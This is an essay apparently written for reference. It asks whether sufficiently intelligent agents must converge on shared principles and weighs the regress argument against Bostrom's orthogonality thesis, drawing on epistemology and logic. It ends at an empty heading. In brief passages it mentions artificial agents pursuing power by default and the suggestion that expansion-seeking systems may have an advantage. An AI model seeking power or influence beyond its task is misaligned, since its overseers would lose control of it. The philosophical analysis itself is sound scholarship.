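# Must sufficiently intelligent agents converge on the same principles?

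## What does the convergence thesis claim?

The convergence thesis is the claim that all sufficiently intelligent agents come to hold a common set of basic principles of belief and action, wherever they start. A human philosopher, an alien and an artificial mind would end up with the same principles, because none of them could reject those principles without also rejecting the reasoning it used to do so. Immanuel Kant held something close to this about morality, that more rational beings see better what is right and feel more drawn to do it. David Hume denied it. The dispute returned when philosophers began to ask what goals very capable machines would have. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues that intelligence determines little about goals, and he calls the contrary argument, that high intelligence leads to moral behaviour, "a surprisingly common one". His examples include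 Alan Gewirth, who argued in 1978 that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of every other, and a 2008 paper by Waser, which treats certain moralities as attractors towards which any AI will tend, given mild initial constraints.

An agent, here, is any system that forms beliefs and chooses actions in order to bring about goals. It is not always easy to tell whether a system has goals at all, and Armstrong settles for an informal test: if something ends up making ice cream from very different starting positions, ice cream is among its goals. A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake. It wants an instrumental goal only as a means, the way a commuter wants the train to arrive. The stock example in this literature is the paperclip maximiser, a highly intelligent agent whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It may study metallurgy, but only because metallurgy leads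 to more paperclips. (That agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means is a separate claim, instrumental convergence, in which Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least an element of truth where the means is power.)

An agent is coherent when its beliefs, preferences and intentions do not conflict. Coherence does not make them true or good. A coherent set of beliefs can be entirely false, and the paperclip maximiser's preferences are not good even though they are more coherent than most people's.

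### Two senses of intelligence

Much of the disagreement about convergence arises because "sufficiently intelligent" is ambiguous. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, whether or not the ends are sensible. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except when they fall on a future Tuesday. The man would therefore choose agony on a future Tuesday over a twinge on any other day. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be a superb planner and so very intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

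Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, call this instrumental intelligence. They find it in the definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from more than seventy others, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They contrast it with general intelligence, the human kind, which includes the ability to step back from a task and judge whether the goal is worth having. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that winning is not the point and let the child win. Müller and Cannon doubt that anyone can stop an instrumental intelligence from growing into a general one. A Go program that works out that it cannot win if someone switches it off is already reasoning about something outside the game, and they ask why it could never go on to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go.

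The convergence thesis is most plausible when "intelligence" is used in the general sense, which includes the ability to judge goals. Nobody expects a chess engine to develop moral principles by searching more deeply. An agent that can judge goals might develop them, but it needs a standard to judge by, and two agents might use different standards. Müller and Cannon give a reason to expect that a general intelligence would evaluate its goals, but we would need a further argument to show that any two would reach the same conclusions.

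### The regress argument

The regress argument is meant to supply it. The argument has no standard statement, so the version below is a reconstruction, with parts from epistemology (the theory of knowledge and justification), decision theory, metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true) and the theory of artificial agents.

1. An intelligent agent can ask, of any belief or goal it has, what supports it.
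2. The chain of support must end somewhere.
3. An agent that ends the chain at an arbitrary point is incoherent, since it demands support everywhere else and exempts one item for no reason.
4. Only an inescapable principle, one that any attempt to reject it must already use, can end the chain without arbitrariness.
5. The same principles are inescapable for every agent.
6. So all sufficiently intelligent agents converge on those principles.

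A paperclip maximiser wants steel so that it can make paperclips, but it has no further reason for wanting paperclips and could just as well have wanted staples. By step 3 of the argument, this is a fault in the agent, and a more intelligent agent would notice and correct it.

Several steps are open to dispute. Some epistemologists reject step 2 because they allow chains of reasons that loop or continue forever, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* describes. Step 1 presupposes general intelligence and establishes only that the agent *can* ask. The conclusion also requires the agent to treat the lack of an answer as a defect.

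Step 3 looks like the weakest. Coherence is freedom from conflict, and a paperclip maximiser's bare wish for paperclips conflicts with nothing else in it unless the maximiser also holds that every goal needs a reason. A human philosopher may well hold that, but the argument has to show that every intelligent agent does. The conclusion may also establish little. If only some elementary logic passes step 4, agents do converge, but on something that leaves their goals unchanged.

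*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on how loosely people use the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, contains something close to this argument. It lists several conditions under which intelligent machines might come to share motivations. One is that people already seem to have universal axioms about knowledge that have no basis outside themselves, and might turn out to have universal moral axioms of the same kind. Another is that very intelligent agents reason about morality by eliminating incoherent moralities until few remain. The essay presents both as plausible but doesn't argue for them.

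### How a principle can fare by its own standard

Step 4 depends on the idea of an inescapable principle, which is easy to confuse with something weaker, so it helps to start with a principle that isn't inescapable.

A self-undermining principle is one whose acceptance gives the agent grounds to reject it. Conciliationism is the view that someone who disagrees with an equally well-placed thinker should move towards that thinker's view. Philosophers disagree about conciliationism, so a conciliationist who meets able opponents should move towards their view of conciliationism itself. Elga (2007) concludes that the unrestricted view is refuted. Gausselin (2024), in *Conciliationism and the Peer-undermining Problem*, summarises the objection as the charge that conciliationism recommends incompatible responses to the same experience. Elga's remedy is to conciliate on many matters but not on disagreement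 itself. This makes the view coherent but leaves open a question relevant to step 3, which is what justifies the exemption.

A self-supporting principle meets its own standard, but rival principles may also meet theirs. An agent's prior, for example, is the set of probabilities it assigns before it takes account of its evidence. An agent whose prior makes a green sky nearly certain expects that a future self who believed in a blue sky would be mistaken, so it declines to rewrite itself to believe in one. An agent that starts out nearly certain of a blue sky declines to rewrite itself to believe in a green one for the same reason. Both priors are reflectively stable, meaning that each agent would choose to keep its prior after examining it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky edited with others, makes the general point that all priors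 are, by default, equally stable in this way. Both agents would still look at the sky and revise their beliefs if they understood that their sensors carry information, but neither agent's approval of its prior shows that the prior was a good one.

The usual candidate for an inescapable principle is modus ponens, the rule that takes a reasoner from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". Suppose an agent argues: if a rule leads from truths to falsehoods, I should drop it; modus ponens does so; therefore I should drop modus ponens. The last step uses modus ponens. An agent could stop using the rule without giving any argument, but it could not reason its way out by this route. Armstrong adds that a machine could have the final goal of disproving modus ponens within classical logic. It would soon realise that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, and it could go on trying. So even if modus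 ponens is inescapable in argument, it does not limit what an agent can want, and the convergence thesis has to account for this.

### What agents might share, and how many of them

"The same basic principles" can refer to rules of reasoning, which take an agent from evidence to beliefs, rules of choice, which take it from beliefs and goals to actions, or final goals. Krueger's *Let's talk about convergent rationality* discusses the thesis that AI systems must become more "rational", which concerns rules of reasoning and choice. Someone could accept that thesis and still expect no agreement about final goals.

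Agents can share the same rules of reasoning and choice and still have opposite goals. A paperclip maximiser and a paperclip minimiser could have the same prior, the same evidence and the same rule of choice, which is to take the option with the best expected result by the agent's own goal. If both considered a plan that would yield a thousand paperclips and another that would yield a million, they would agree on both forecasts, but the maximiser would pick the second plan and the minimiser the first. No further fact or rule of inference would make them choose the same plan. Armstrong also describes an "anti-agent", whose single goal is to thwart the plans of one other agent. It would be most effective if it shared all of that agent's beliefs about the world.

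The thesis also varies in strength. In its strongest version, all sufficiently intelligent agents necessarily converge. In weaker versions, most of them do, or those that survive some process of selection do. The regress argument, if it works, establishes the strongest version, because an inescapable principle applies to every agent. A single possible exception would refute that version.

A claim about most agents needs a different kind of evidence, and it depends on which agents are in question. If nearly all developers want machines with human-friendly motives, and such machines are not much harder to build than others, most machines will have such motives. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* gives this as the first of its possible routes to agreement. The machines would share goals because their makers did, not because of the regress of reasons.

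Another argument for convergence appeals to selection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values are not separate, because they evolved together in living organisms and both served survival and growth. This is hardly controversial as a claim about evolved creatures. Bostrom would not be surprised to find an intelligent alien that cared about food, injury and offspring, but he denies that an artificial mind must care about any of them. The history of organisms cannot settle what is possible for a mind with a different origin.

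### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the standard opposing view to convergence. It holds that intelligence and final goals are independent, so "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The thesis allows for exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong also excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down.

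If intelligence is understood in the instrumental sense, the orthogonality thesis contradicts the version of convergence on which every sufficiently intelligent agent must have its final goals from some common set. Armstrong considers the same dispute for machines that humans could build. He distinguishes Convergence, the claim that all such superintelligences "would have one of a small set of goals", from Incompleteness, the claim that there are large categories of goals they could not have. Incompleteness is a much weaker claim, but it would still contradict orthogonality for those machines.

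The orthogonality thesis is compatible with convergence on rules of reasoning and rules of choice, because a paperclip maximiser that predicted badly or chose at random would make few paperclips. It is also compatible with most intelligent agents sharing final goals, because the possibility of one agent that wants paperclips is almost no evidence of how many actual agents will want them. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* fairly criticises readers for moving from that possibility to the belief that intelligence and motivation are statistically unrelated.

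The weak and strong forms of orthogonality have different implications for selection. In the weak form given by Arbital, at least one possible agent design optimises for paperclips. In the strong form, such an agent also need not be twisted or inefficient, because its goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to get paperclips, which people could readily do if rich aliens paid for each one. If the strong form is true, paperclip maximisers would not be selected against for thinking inefficiently, but they could still face other selection pressures. In the comments on the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that systems which simply want to reproduce and expand their influence may have a fundamental advantage. Yudkowsky had given orthogonality a 99% probability and proposed counting it as true if a paperclip maximiser could be about 95% as cognitively efficient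 as any other agent with equal resources. Christiano thought 99% was far too high even for a threshold of 50% efficiency, though at that threshold he would at least have said "very likely".

According to Bostrom, the orthogonality thesis is compatible with objective moral facts, even if anyone who fully grasped them would be moved to act on them, because a brilliant planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them. A defender of the regress argument can grant this and answer that such a planner is not intelligent in the general sense, so it was never among the agents expected to converge. Yudkowsky and his co-editors hold that the label makes no practical difference, because an agent able to build a shell around a star to collect its energy is equally powerful whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

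## What could bring a chain of reasons to an end?

According to steps 2 to 4 of the regress argument, every chain of support ends somewhere, an agent that ends one arbitrarily is incoherent, and only an inescapable principle provides an end that isn't arbitrary. Iwasa (2013), in *Moral Applicability of Agrippa's Trilemma*, traces the problem behind these steps to the Five Modes of Agrippa, a set of arguments from the ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics. Someone who tries to justify a claim could keep giving grounds forever, but nobody can do that in practice. They could return to a ground they gave earlier, but that won't convince anyone who doubted it. Or they could stop at a ground without support, but that looks arbitrary.

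Suppose a driver believes that a bridge will hold her lorry. Her reason is the posted weight limit, she trusts the limit because engineers set it, and she trusts engineers because the bridges they rate rarely collapse. If someone asks why past bridges are any guide to this one, she can look for another reason, return to one she has already given, or say that she takes it for granted.

The German philosopher Hans Albert revived the problem in 1968 as the Münchhausen trilemma, named after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. According to WordDisk's *Agrippa's trilemma*, Albert thinks an arbitrary stop suspends the principle of sufficient reason, which says that everything needs an adequate ground. He concludes that certain justification is impossible. Once people give up on certainty, though, he lets them stop wherever they like, provided they are ready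 to start criticising again at that point. He therefore treats an arbitrary stop as a failure to reach certainty rather than a contradiction in the person who stops, which is a much milder verdict than step 3 requires.

### Foundations, webs and endless chains

Foundationalists accept that chains of reasons end but deny that the end has to be arbitrary. Howard-Snyder and Coffman, in *Three Arguments Against Foundationalism*, define a basic belief as one that is justified by something other than the person's other beliefs or the relations among them. A standard example is the belief that one has a headache, which is supported by the headache itself and not by a further belief. "She has no reason for it" can therefore mean either that she has no further belief to cite or that nothing supports the belief at all, and the belief is arbitrary only in the second case.

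If foundationalists are right about headaches, step 4 is false. A person's belief that they have a headache would end a chain of reasons without being arbitrary, even though it is not inescapable, since anyone without a headache can reject it. Such beliefs would also end the chain at a different place for each agent. A defender of the regress argument would have to say that these beliefs need support from general principles, perhaps about the reliability of introspection, and that the chain really ends with those principles.

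Coherentists hold that beliefs support one another in a large web rather than a chain, much like the answers in a crossword, and that a belief is justified because it fits the whole. This is more defensible than a short circle of reasons, but two webs can each be coherent and still conflict, as the rival priors about the colour of the sky did.

Peter Klein defends infinitism, the view that the chain of reasons never ends and never repeats. He holds that foundationalism violates a principle against arbitrariness and that coherentism violates a principle against circularity. According to *Human knowledge and the infinite progress of reasoning*, neither view can be adjusted to solve the regress problem. An endless chain requires a further reason to be available whenever someone asks for one, but it doesn't require a person to recite infinitely many.

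*Epistemology Notes*, a set of teaching notes, contains an objection to both circles and endless chains. Write b for the belief in question and r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the reasons behind it. Each link in the chain establishes only a conditional:

- b has justification if r₁ does;
- r₁ has justification if r₂ does;
- r₂ has justification if r₃ does, and so on.

All of these conditionals could be true even if none of the beliefs had any justification, so even an infinite list of them does not entail that b has any. The same is true if the list forms a circle. Coherentists and infinitists can answer that justification belongs to the structure as a whole, rather than passing from one belief to the next. But then they must explain how the structure gets it. According to the notes, the objection can also lead to scepticism instead of foundationalism, if foundations fail too.

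Another way to avoid the infinite regress is to let context determine whether one thing is a reason for another. *Finite Reasons Without Foundations* (2014) does this while keeping both of Klein's principles. The driver's appeal to the weight limit may be enough at the roadside but not at a public inquiry.

Epistemologists have not settled which of these accounts is right, and none of them gives the convergence thesis much support. Basic beliefs differ from agent to agent, whole webs of belief can differ, and neither an endless chain of reasons nor one whose end depends on context ensures that two agents will have the same reasons. The argument for convergence needs a stopping point that leads agents to common principles, and the best place to look for one is in reasoning itself.

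### What the Tortoise refused to do

Lewis Carroll, the Oxford mathematician who wrote the Alice books, published a short dialogue on this subject in the journal *Mind*. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note in an introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that it drew no response in his lifetime, although serious logicians had immediately taken up a logical puzzle he published the year before. Philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic.

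Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), begins after the famous race. Achilles has caught the Tortoise and is sitting on its back. The Tortoise offers him another race-course, which most people think they can finish in two or three steps although it has infinitely many. It takes a fragment of argument from Euclid, which runs roughly as follows:

- (A) Any things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
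- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) So those two sides are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that a reader could resist Z in two ways. One reader might grant that Z follows from A and B but doubt that A and B are true. Another might grant A and B but doubt that Z follows. The Tortoise then plays the second reader and challenges Achilles to force it, logically, to accept Z.

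Achilles asks it to accept one more statement:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise agrees, as soon as he has written C in his notebook. Achilles says that it must now accept Z, and the Tortoise asks why. Because Z follows from A, B and C, he says. But that is another hypothetical, the Tortoise replies, and someone might accept A, B and C without seeing that it was true. So Achilles has to write it down as well:

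- (D) If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D and asks what would happen if it still refused Z. Achilles answers that logic would force it to accept Z. The Tortoise says any such rule of logic is worth writing down, and this one becomes E. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

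Achilles adds premises endlessly but never gets nearer to Z. The Tortoise accepts everything in the notebook but doesn't draw the conclusion. C describes a permissible step, but accepting C is not the same as taking that step. Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles* quotes the philosopher Peter Winch's point that learning to infer "is learning to do something". If a mind had to receive each rule of inference as a premise, it would need a further rule to apply that premise, and so on forever. Any mind that an argument can move must therefore already follow some rule that it can't have got from an argument.

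This supports step 2 by showing that a chain of premises can end in something that is not a premise. The driver's reasoning ends partly in beliefs she could list and partly in habits of inference she simply has. It gives less support to the claim that everyone's chains end in the same place. Carroll shows that a reasoner must follow some rule, but that does not mean there is one rule all reasoners must share.

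The Tortoise also never contradicts itself, so it is coherent. It accepts A, B and C but withholds judgement on Z, whereas denying Z would have produced a contradiction. Many philosophers would still call it irrational, because they expect a reasoner to draw obvious conclusions as well as avoid contradictions.

Achilles might have got further by pointing out that the Tortoise itself uses modus ponens. It argues, in effect, that if it hasn't granted E, it needn't grant Z, and that it hasn't granted E, so it needn't grant Z.

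### Turning the objection on the objector

Philosophers call that move retorsion. The defender of a principle shows that the opponent uses it while attacking it. Aristotle defended the principle of non-contradiction this way in Book IV of the *Metaphysics*. He thought nobody could prove it from anything more basic, so he asked the opponent only to say something meaningful. Anyone who means one thing by a word and not its opposite already relies on the principle. Aristotle thought that someone who refuses to say anything meaningful is no better than a plant, and that there is no point in arguing with him.

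The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* mentions this as a possible forerunner of the transcendental arguments Kant made famous. Someone making such an argument starts from something the sceptic grants, such as that we have experiences in a certain order, and claims that this would be impossible unless something the sceptic doubts were true. These arguments don't work against a sceptic who doubts the laws of logic or refuses to grant any starting point.

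Karl-Otto Apel, a German philosopher and Albert's chief opponent on this question, built his theory on performative contradiction, a conflict between what a person says and what saying it presupposes. "I cannot construct a meaningful sentence" is an example. As Iwasa reports, Apel counts something as an ultimate foundation of argument if it passes two tests. Nobody can dispute it in argument without a performative contradiction, and nobody can deduce it without assuming it. He thus presents the failure of proof, which Albert takes as a sign of trouble, as part of what marks a true foundation. (Apel thought that some of these foundations were moral, including the equal rights of everyone taking part in a discussion.)

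Albert replied that the trilemma arises for induction and transcendental arguments as well as for deduction, and for attempts to justify the criteria by which we judge any of them. If a critic asks why a performative contradiction should count against anything, Apel must give a further reason, argue in a circle, or stop.

Gerard Radnitzky, another critic of Apel, reduces the case to two premises: anyone who wishes to argue must accept the rules of argument, and you have begun to argue. If the first premise is a definition, he says, it is empty. If it is a substantial claim about arguing, it could be mistaken, and so could the second premise. He adds that a person can reject the rules of argument without arguing against them, for instance through psychosis, or by stilling the inner dialogue, as some yoga exercises are meant to do.

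Albert reaches the trilemma by reasoning, and Viktor Kraft objected that he thereby justifies at least the conclusion that justification is impossible. Iwasa responds by exempting the trilemma from its own scope, along with whatever it presupposes, including some principles of logic. That seems right, but it doesn't prove those principles, since Iwasa also holds that every attempt to justify them is circular. Retorsion does establish that some logic is common ground among people who argue, including sceptics.

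William Warren Bartley, a philosopher in the same critical tradition as Albert, doubts that even this binds everyone. An irrationalist who doesn't claim to be consistent won't mind being called inconsistent. He can also use arguments without believing in them, because they persuade rationalists. An artificial agent could likewise produce whatever proofs persuade its audience while reaching its own conclusions some other way, though that way would still have to be workable.

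Bartley also considers the logical paradoxes possible grounds for distrusting logic. If the sentence "This sentence is false" is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true, so careful reasoning leads to a contradiction. Bartley concedes that anyone who rejects logic for this reason presupposes it, but asks whether accepting logic that led to illogic would be any more consistent. A rule could then be inescapable and still undermine itself. Logicians usually respond by revising some assumption about truth or self-reference and keeping most of the logic. Still, the paradoxes show that a rule is not guaranteed to be sound just because every argument against it uses it.

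### Believing what one must

Barry Stroud raised a more general objection in 1968. A transcendental argument claims that something undeniable, such as language, is possible only if some proposition S is true. Stroud answers that "it is enough to make language possible if we believe that S is true". For example, perhaps nobody could speak or think without believing in lasting objects, but they could speak just as well if that belief were false. To get from "we must believe S" to "S is true", the arguer needs what Stroud calls a bridge of necessity between our psychology and the world.

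One could get from what we must believe to what is true by adopting verificationism, the view that a sentence has meaning only if we can determine whether it is true. But verificationism would refute the sceptic by itself, so the transcendental argument would be unnecessary.

Stroud does allow that such arguments can show a belief to be invulnerable. Schüz's *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments* (2023) explains this by comparison with the sentence "I believe that it is raining and it is not raining". Both halves could be true, since the speaker may be wrong about the weather, but nobody can sincerely assert the whole. Similarly, if thinking requires believing S, anyone who denies S also believes it and is in the same position as someone asserting that sentence, even though S might be false.

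Stroud's objection is less damaging to the convergence thesis than to the case against scepticism. The thesis concerns what intelligent agents will believe, and Stroud grants that some beliefs may be unavoidable for anyone who thinks. If one of them were a condition of all thought, every thinking agent would share it, whether or not it was true. But transcendental arguments usually begin from how "we" experience or judge, and a further argument is needed to show that "we" includes alien minds. Stroud's objection also counts against the idea, in step 4, that a belief isn't arbitrary if it is inescapable. An agent may stop asking for reasons at a belief because it can't give that belief up, but this is no evidence that the belief is true.

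Schüz argues that Stroud's objection itself depends on a transcendental argument. Stroud needs his replacement of truth by belief to work against every transcendental argument, and Schüz thinks he can secure this only by arguing that a certain conception of objectivity is indispensable to anyone who ascribes beliefs about the world. That conception requires a distinction between empirical and transcendental truths, and Stroud's objection then applies only to the empirical ones. Schüz compares transcendental beliefs to the standard metre in Paris, which people used to measure other lengths but could not sensibly measure against itself. The comparison suggests how a belief could be beyond question without being supported by evidence. It is less helpful for showing that all minds must agree, because people can measure length by other standards, such as the yard. Schüz would need to show that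 objectivity, unlike length, can have only one standard.

### Trust without a proof

The British philosopher Crispin Wright argues that people are warranted in trusting some things without having gathered any evidence for them. He calls these warrants entitlements. Every inquiry takes some things for granted, such as that one's senses are working. Wright holds that an inquirer may rationally trust such a presupposition if there is no sufficient reason to doubt it and any attempt to check it would rest on other presuppositions that are no more secure. If he is right, a chain of reasons can end in something unsupported without any fault in the agent, and step 3 fails. Two inquirers who begin from different presuppositions might each meet these conditions, so entitlement alone doesn't make them converge.

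Yudkowsky is less willing to exempt anything from scrutiny. In the 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, he writes that "Everything, without exception, needs justification". He applies this to his own brain and to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts. He asks how well each has worked, and whether the universe looks like a place where it would work. He has to answer with the same brain and standards, because he has no others. He distinguishes this from declaring an assumption off limits. The inquiry never stops, but it eventually circles back in what he calls a reflective loop.

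His example of a bad circle is a sheet of paper with two statements on it: that everything on the sheet is true, and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. There is no plausible account of how a fact about helium would have got onto the sheet, whereas the human brain's reliability can be explained by natural selection, which would have eliminated brains that were hopeless at prediction. The essay also considers a believer who trusts the Bible because it contains the claim that it is reliable. Any reason to doubt the book is an equal reason to doubt that claim, so the believer can find and correct a fault from inside the circle.

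A circular check that an agent can fail is a real test, unlike the one with the sheet of paper, but passing it proves little. Yudkowsky raises the worry that most randomly generated minds would still be wrong once they became self-consistent. He answers that natural selection did not generate us at random. But we know about natural selection only through the faculties being tested, as he would readily admit. An agent with a different history could run the same test on itself and approve different rules, for example about whether the future will resemble the past.

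Yudkowsky denies that any argument could persuade every possible mind. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* asks the reader to imagine a mind in which a transistor gives a positive voltage when the mind assents to an argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor, from which a little grey man climbs out at that moment and makes the voltage negative. No argument, however good, can prevent this, because whether a mind finds an argument compelling depends on how the mind works. He thinks people overlook this because they imagine a ghost in the machine that could look over its own code and overrule it. He adds that removing all of a mind's assumptions in order to persuade it from nothing would leave something like a rock.

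He also argues that there are 2 to the power of a trillion possible minds that take a trillion bits to describe, so any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. But claims that follow from what it is to be a mind have no exceptions, however many minds there are. The convergence thesis also concerns only sufficiently intelligent minds, and a mind with a grey man in it may be too defective to count as one.

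Defenders of convergence can use this reply only if they define intelligence independently of the arguments in question. If a mind counts as intelligent only if it accepts certain proofs, the thesis is true merely by definition. They could instead define intelligence by success at prediction or at achieving goals, and then show that an agent with different principles would do badly. This seems promising for basic logic. A mind that could never get from "if I drink this, I will die" and "I don't want to die" to not drinking would soon die. The argument would then rest on evidence about what works and would no longer involve the regress of reasons.

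### Is an arbitrary stopping point incoherent?

An arbitrary stopping point has no reason behind it, but that alone does not make it incoherent. A paperclip maximiser that wants paperclips for no further reason violates only the rule that every belief and goal must have a reason, and it may not accept that rule.

Even a maximiser that accepted the demand could restore coherence by giving up the demand instead of the paperclips. It could also restrict the demand to means. The rule that every means needs an end is sensible, and it doesn't apply to final goals. The difference between a means and an end is a reason to treat them differently, so the agent is not exempting one item for no reason, contrary to Step 3.

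The regress argument therefore needs two more premises to show incoherence. The first is that every sufficiently intelligent agent accepts the universal demand for reasons, for its final goals as well as its beliefs. The second is that no such agent can escape the conflict by dropping or restricting the demand. The simplest way to support both would be to show that the demand is inescapable, but it doesn't appear to be. Someone who argues against it because finite minds run out of reasons is giving a reason for one claim, without committing herself to having a reason for everything. This makes the demand easier to reject without relying on it than modus ponens is.

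The universal demand also rules out too much. According to Iwasa, the basic principles of logic have no non-circular justification, so an agent that held nothing without a non-circular reason would have to give up the principles that step 4 relies on. A defender could amend the demand to require reasons only for what an agent could coherently give up. This would allow logic and still rule out the bare wish for paperclips. But an agent could also coherently give up the amended demand, so by its own standard the demand needs a reason. The defender might say that agents who follow it do better at getting what they want. A paperclip maximiser would find that hard to accept, since an agent that stops wanting paperclips will probably make fewer of them.

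## Are there rules of reasoning that no agent can reject?

Retorsion shows that people who argue with one another share some logic, but not how much. An agent must also learn from what it sees, and its reasons for trusting a bridge or a loaf of bread usually rest on some habit of learning. Candidates for rules that every agent must follow therefore include the ban on contradictions, the expectation that the future will resemble the past, the laws of probability, and a few methods that inquiry seems to require.

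### Accepting a contradiction without accepting everything

According to the law of non-contradiction, a statement and its negation are never both true. Aristotle thought this the most certain of all principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) reports that later philosophers mostly agreed and that few tried to defend the law at length.

The usual case for the law rests on what a single contradiction would let in. Suppose the lorry driver believes both that the bridge will hold and that it won't. She could then reason as follows:

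- The bridge will hold.
- So either the bridge will hold or my lorry is a giraffe.
- The bridge will not hold.
- So my lorry is a giraffe.

The same steps could prove any other statement, not just the one about the giraffe. Logicians call this explosion, and Priest, Tanaka and Weber (2026) note in *Paraconsistent Logic* that most standard alternatives to classical logic allow it too. An agent that accepted one contradiction and followed such steps wherever they led would believe everything, including that it should cross and that it should turn back, so its beliefs would no longer help it choose.

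Graham Priest, the best-known defender of true contradictions, accepts a few of them anyway. His main example is "This sentence is not true", a variant of the paradox that troubled Bartley. Most logicians look for a mistake in the reasoning that leads to the contradiction, but Priest accepts the contradiction. He avoids explosion by rejecting the last step of the driver's argument. Anyone who infers Q from "P or Q" and "not P" assumes that P and "not P" can't both be true. If P is both true and false, then "P or Q" and "not P" are both true, but Q may still be false and not true. A logic without explosion is called paraconsistent. The view that some contradictions are true is dialetheism, and the view that everything is true is trivialism. Priest thinks Aristotle often confuses the two and argues only against trivialism, which Priest also rejects.

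Terence Parsons objected that a dialetheist has trouble disagreeing with anyone. If you assert something and Priest asserts its negation, he may still agree with you, since he might think both are true. Priest answers that rejecting a statement is a separate act from accepting its negation, and that he can reject what you said. Other critics worry that nobody could argue a dialetheist out of a belief, because he could accept any conclusion that contradicts it and keep the belief too. The reply is that a contradiction needs evidence like any other claim. A good argument that the paradoxical sentence is both true and false doesn't support the claim that Brisbane both is and isn't in Australia.

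These replies seem to show that an agent can reject the law of non-contradiction in its general form, since Priest argues against it and still reasons competently. But he does need the weaker principle that some statements deserve rejection. A trivialist accepts every statement, including the law of non-contradiction, and so cannot object to it. The weaker principle may well be inescapable, but it leaves an agent free to reject almost anything.

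Even modus ponens has a critic among logicians. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then everything is true." Suppose C is true. Then what it states is the case, and by modus ponens everything is true. This shows that if C is true, everything is true, which is what C states. So C is true, and by modus ponens again, everything is true. This argument, known as Curry's paradox, never uses negation, so dialetheists cannot escape it just by accepting contradictions. Most logicians reject a different step, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dialetheism, Laura Goodship recommended giving up modus ponens. A logician who did so could still use the rule to reason about bridges and poisons, where no sentence refers to itself, and agents that need to get things done would probably all keep it for such cases.

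### Expecting the past not to repeat

David Hume argued that nothing guarantees that tomorrow's bread will be as nourishing as today's. Logic can't prove it, because there is no contradiction in supposing that bread will start to poison people. And anyone who argues from the fact that bread has always been nourishing, or that such expectations have usually come true, already assumes that the future will resemble the past.

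Some philosophers accept a circular justification of induction. They would argue that most inductive inferences have succeeded so far, so most inductive inferences succeed. This argument uses induction but does not assume as a premise that induction is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* quotes Marc Lange's suggestion that we can reasonably ask only that a fundamental form of reasoning endorse itself, because there is nothing more basic to turn to.

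But the opposite habit passes the same test. A counter-inductive reasoner expects patterns to break. Every evening it predicts that the sun won't rise, and after a thousand mornings it has been wrong a thousand times. By its own rule, it should keep its method, because it expects the run of failures to end. Each further mistake makes it more confident. It would have grounds to doubt its method only if its predictions began to come true, because it would then expect them to start failing.

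Max Black hoped to avoid the circle by arranging arguments in levels. Rules for predicting events belong to the first level, arguments about how well those rules work belong to the second, and so on without end. The University of Lisbon's course notes *The Problem of Induction* present Brian Skyrms's reply that a counter-inductive reasoner can use the same system and justify each level from the one above. David Papineau concedes that an inductive defence of induction persuades neither a sceptic nor a counter-inductivist, but he values it as a check that our beliefs are consistent. That is a modest and reasonable claim, but agents with opposite habits could each run the check and still disagree.

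Coherence rules out a crude version of counter-induction, but not a more careful one. Suppose a third of the balls drawn from an urn are red, a third blue and a third green. Most of the balls drawn are not red, so the crude reasoner concludes that at least half of all the balls are red. The same reasoning implies that at least half are blue and at least half are green, which is impossible. The more careful version is coherent, and sometimes correct. For example, someone turning over cards from a shuffled pack should think black more likely after a run of reds. An agent that expected everything in the world to behave like the pack would be badly mistaken, but it would never contradict itself.

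Treating every possible future as equally likely does not help either. An agent that assigns equal probability to every sequence of heads and tails will still think tails as likely as heads after seeing a hundred heads, because half the sequences that begin that way continue with a tail. The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory generalise this result. Under such a distribution, no method of prediction can be expected to do better than guessing.

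Gerhard Schurz has a more promising way to separate the two habits. His strategy, meta-induction, tracks the record of every prediction method available to the agent and averages their predictions, with weights that depend on how each method's success rate compares with the strategy's own. Schurz uses a theorem from machine learning to show that, with finitely many methods, the strategy's long-run success rate matches the best method's, whatever the data. The proof is purely mathematical, so a counter-inductive reasoner that wanted to predict well could follow it. After a thousand sunrises, the strategy would mostly copy the inductive forecaster.

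This supports convergence better than any amount of self-endorsement, because the guarantee does not depend on what the agent expected beforehand. But it only justifies following whichever method has done best. Tom Sterkenburg argues that it supports ordinary induction for the next step at most, since the strategy would drop induction if another method began to do better. Two agents with different methods available could also end up copying different ones.

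### Methods that recommend themselves

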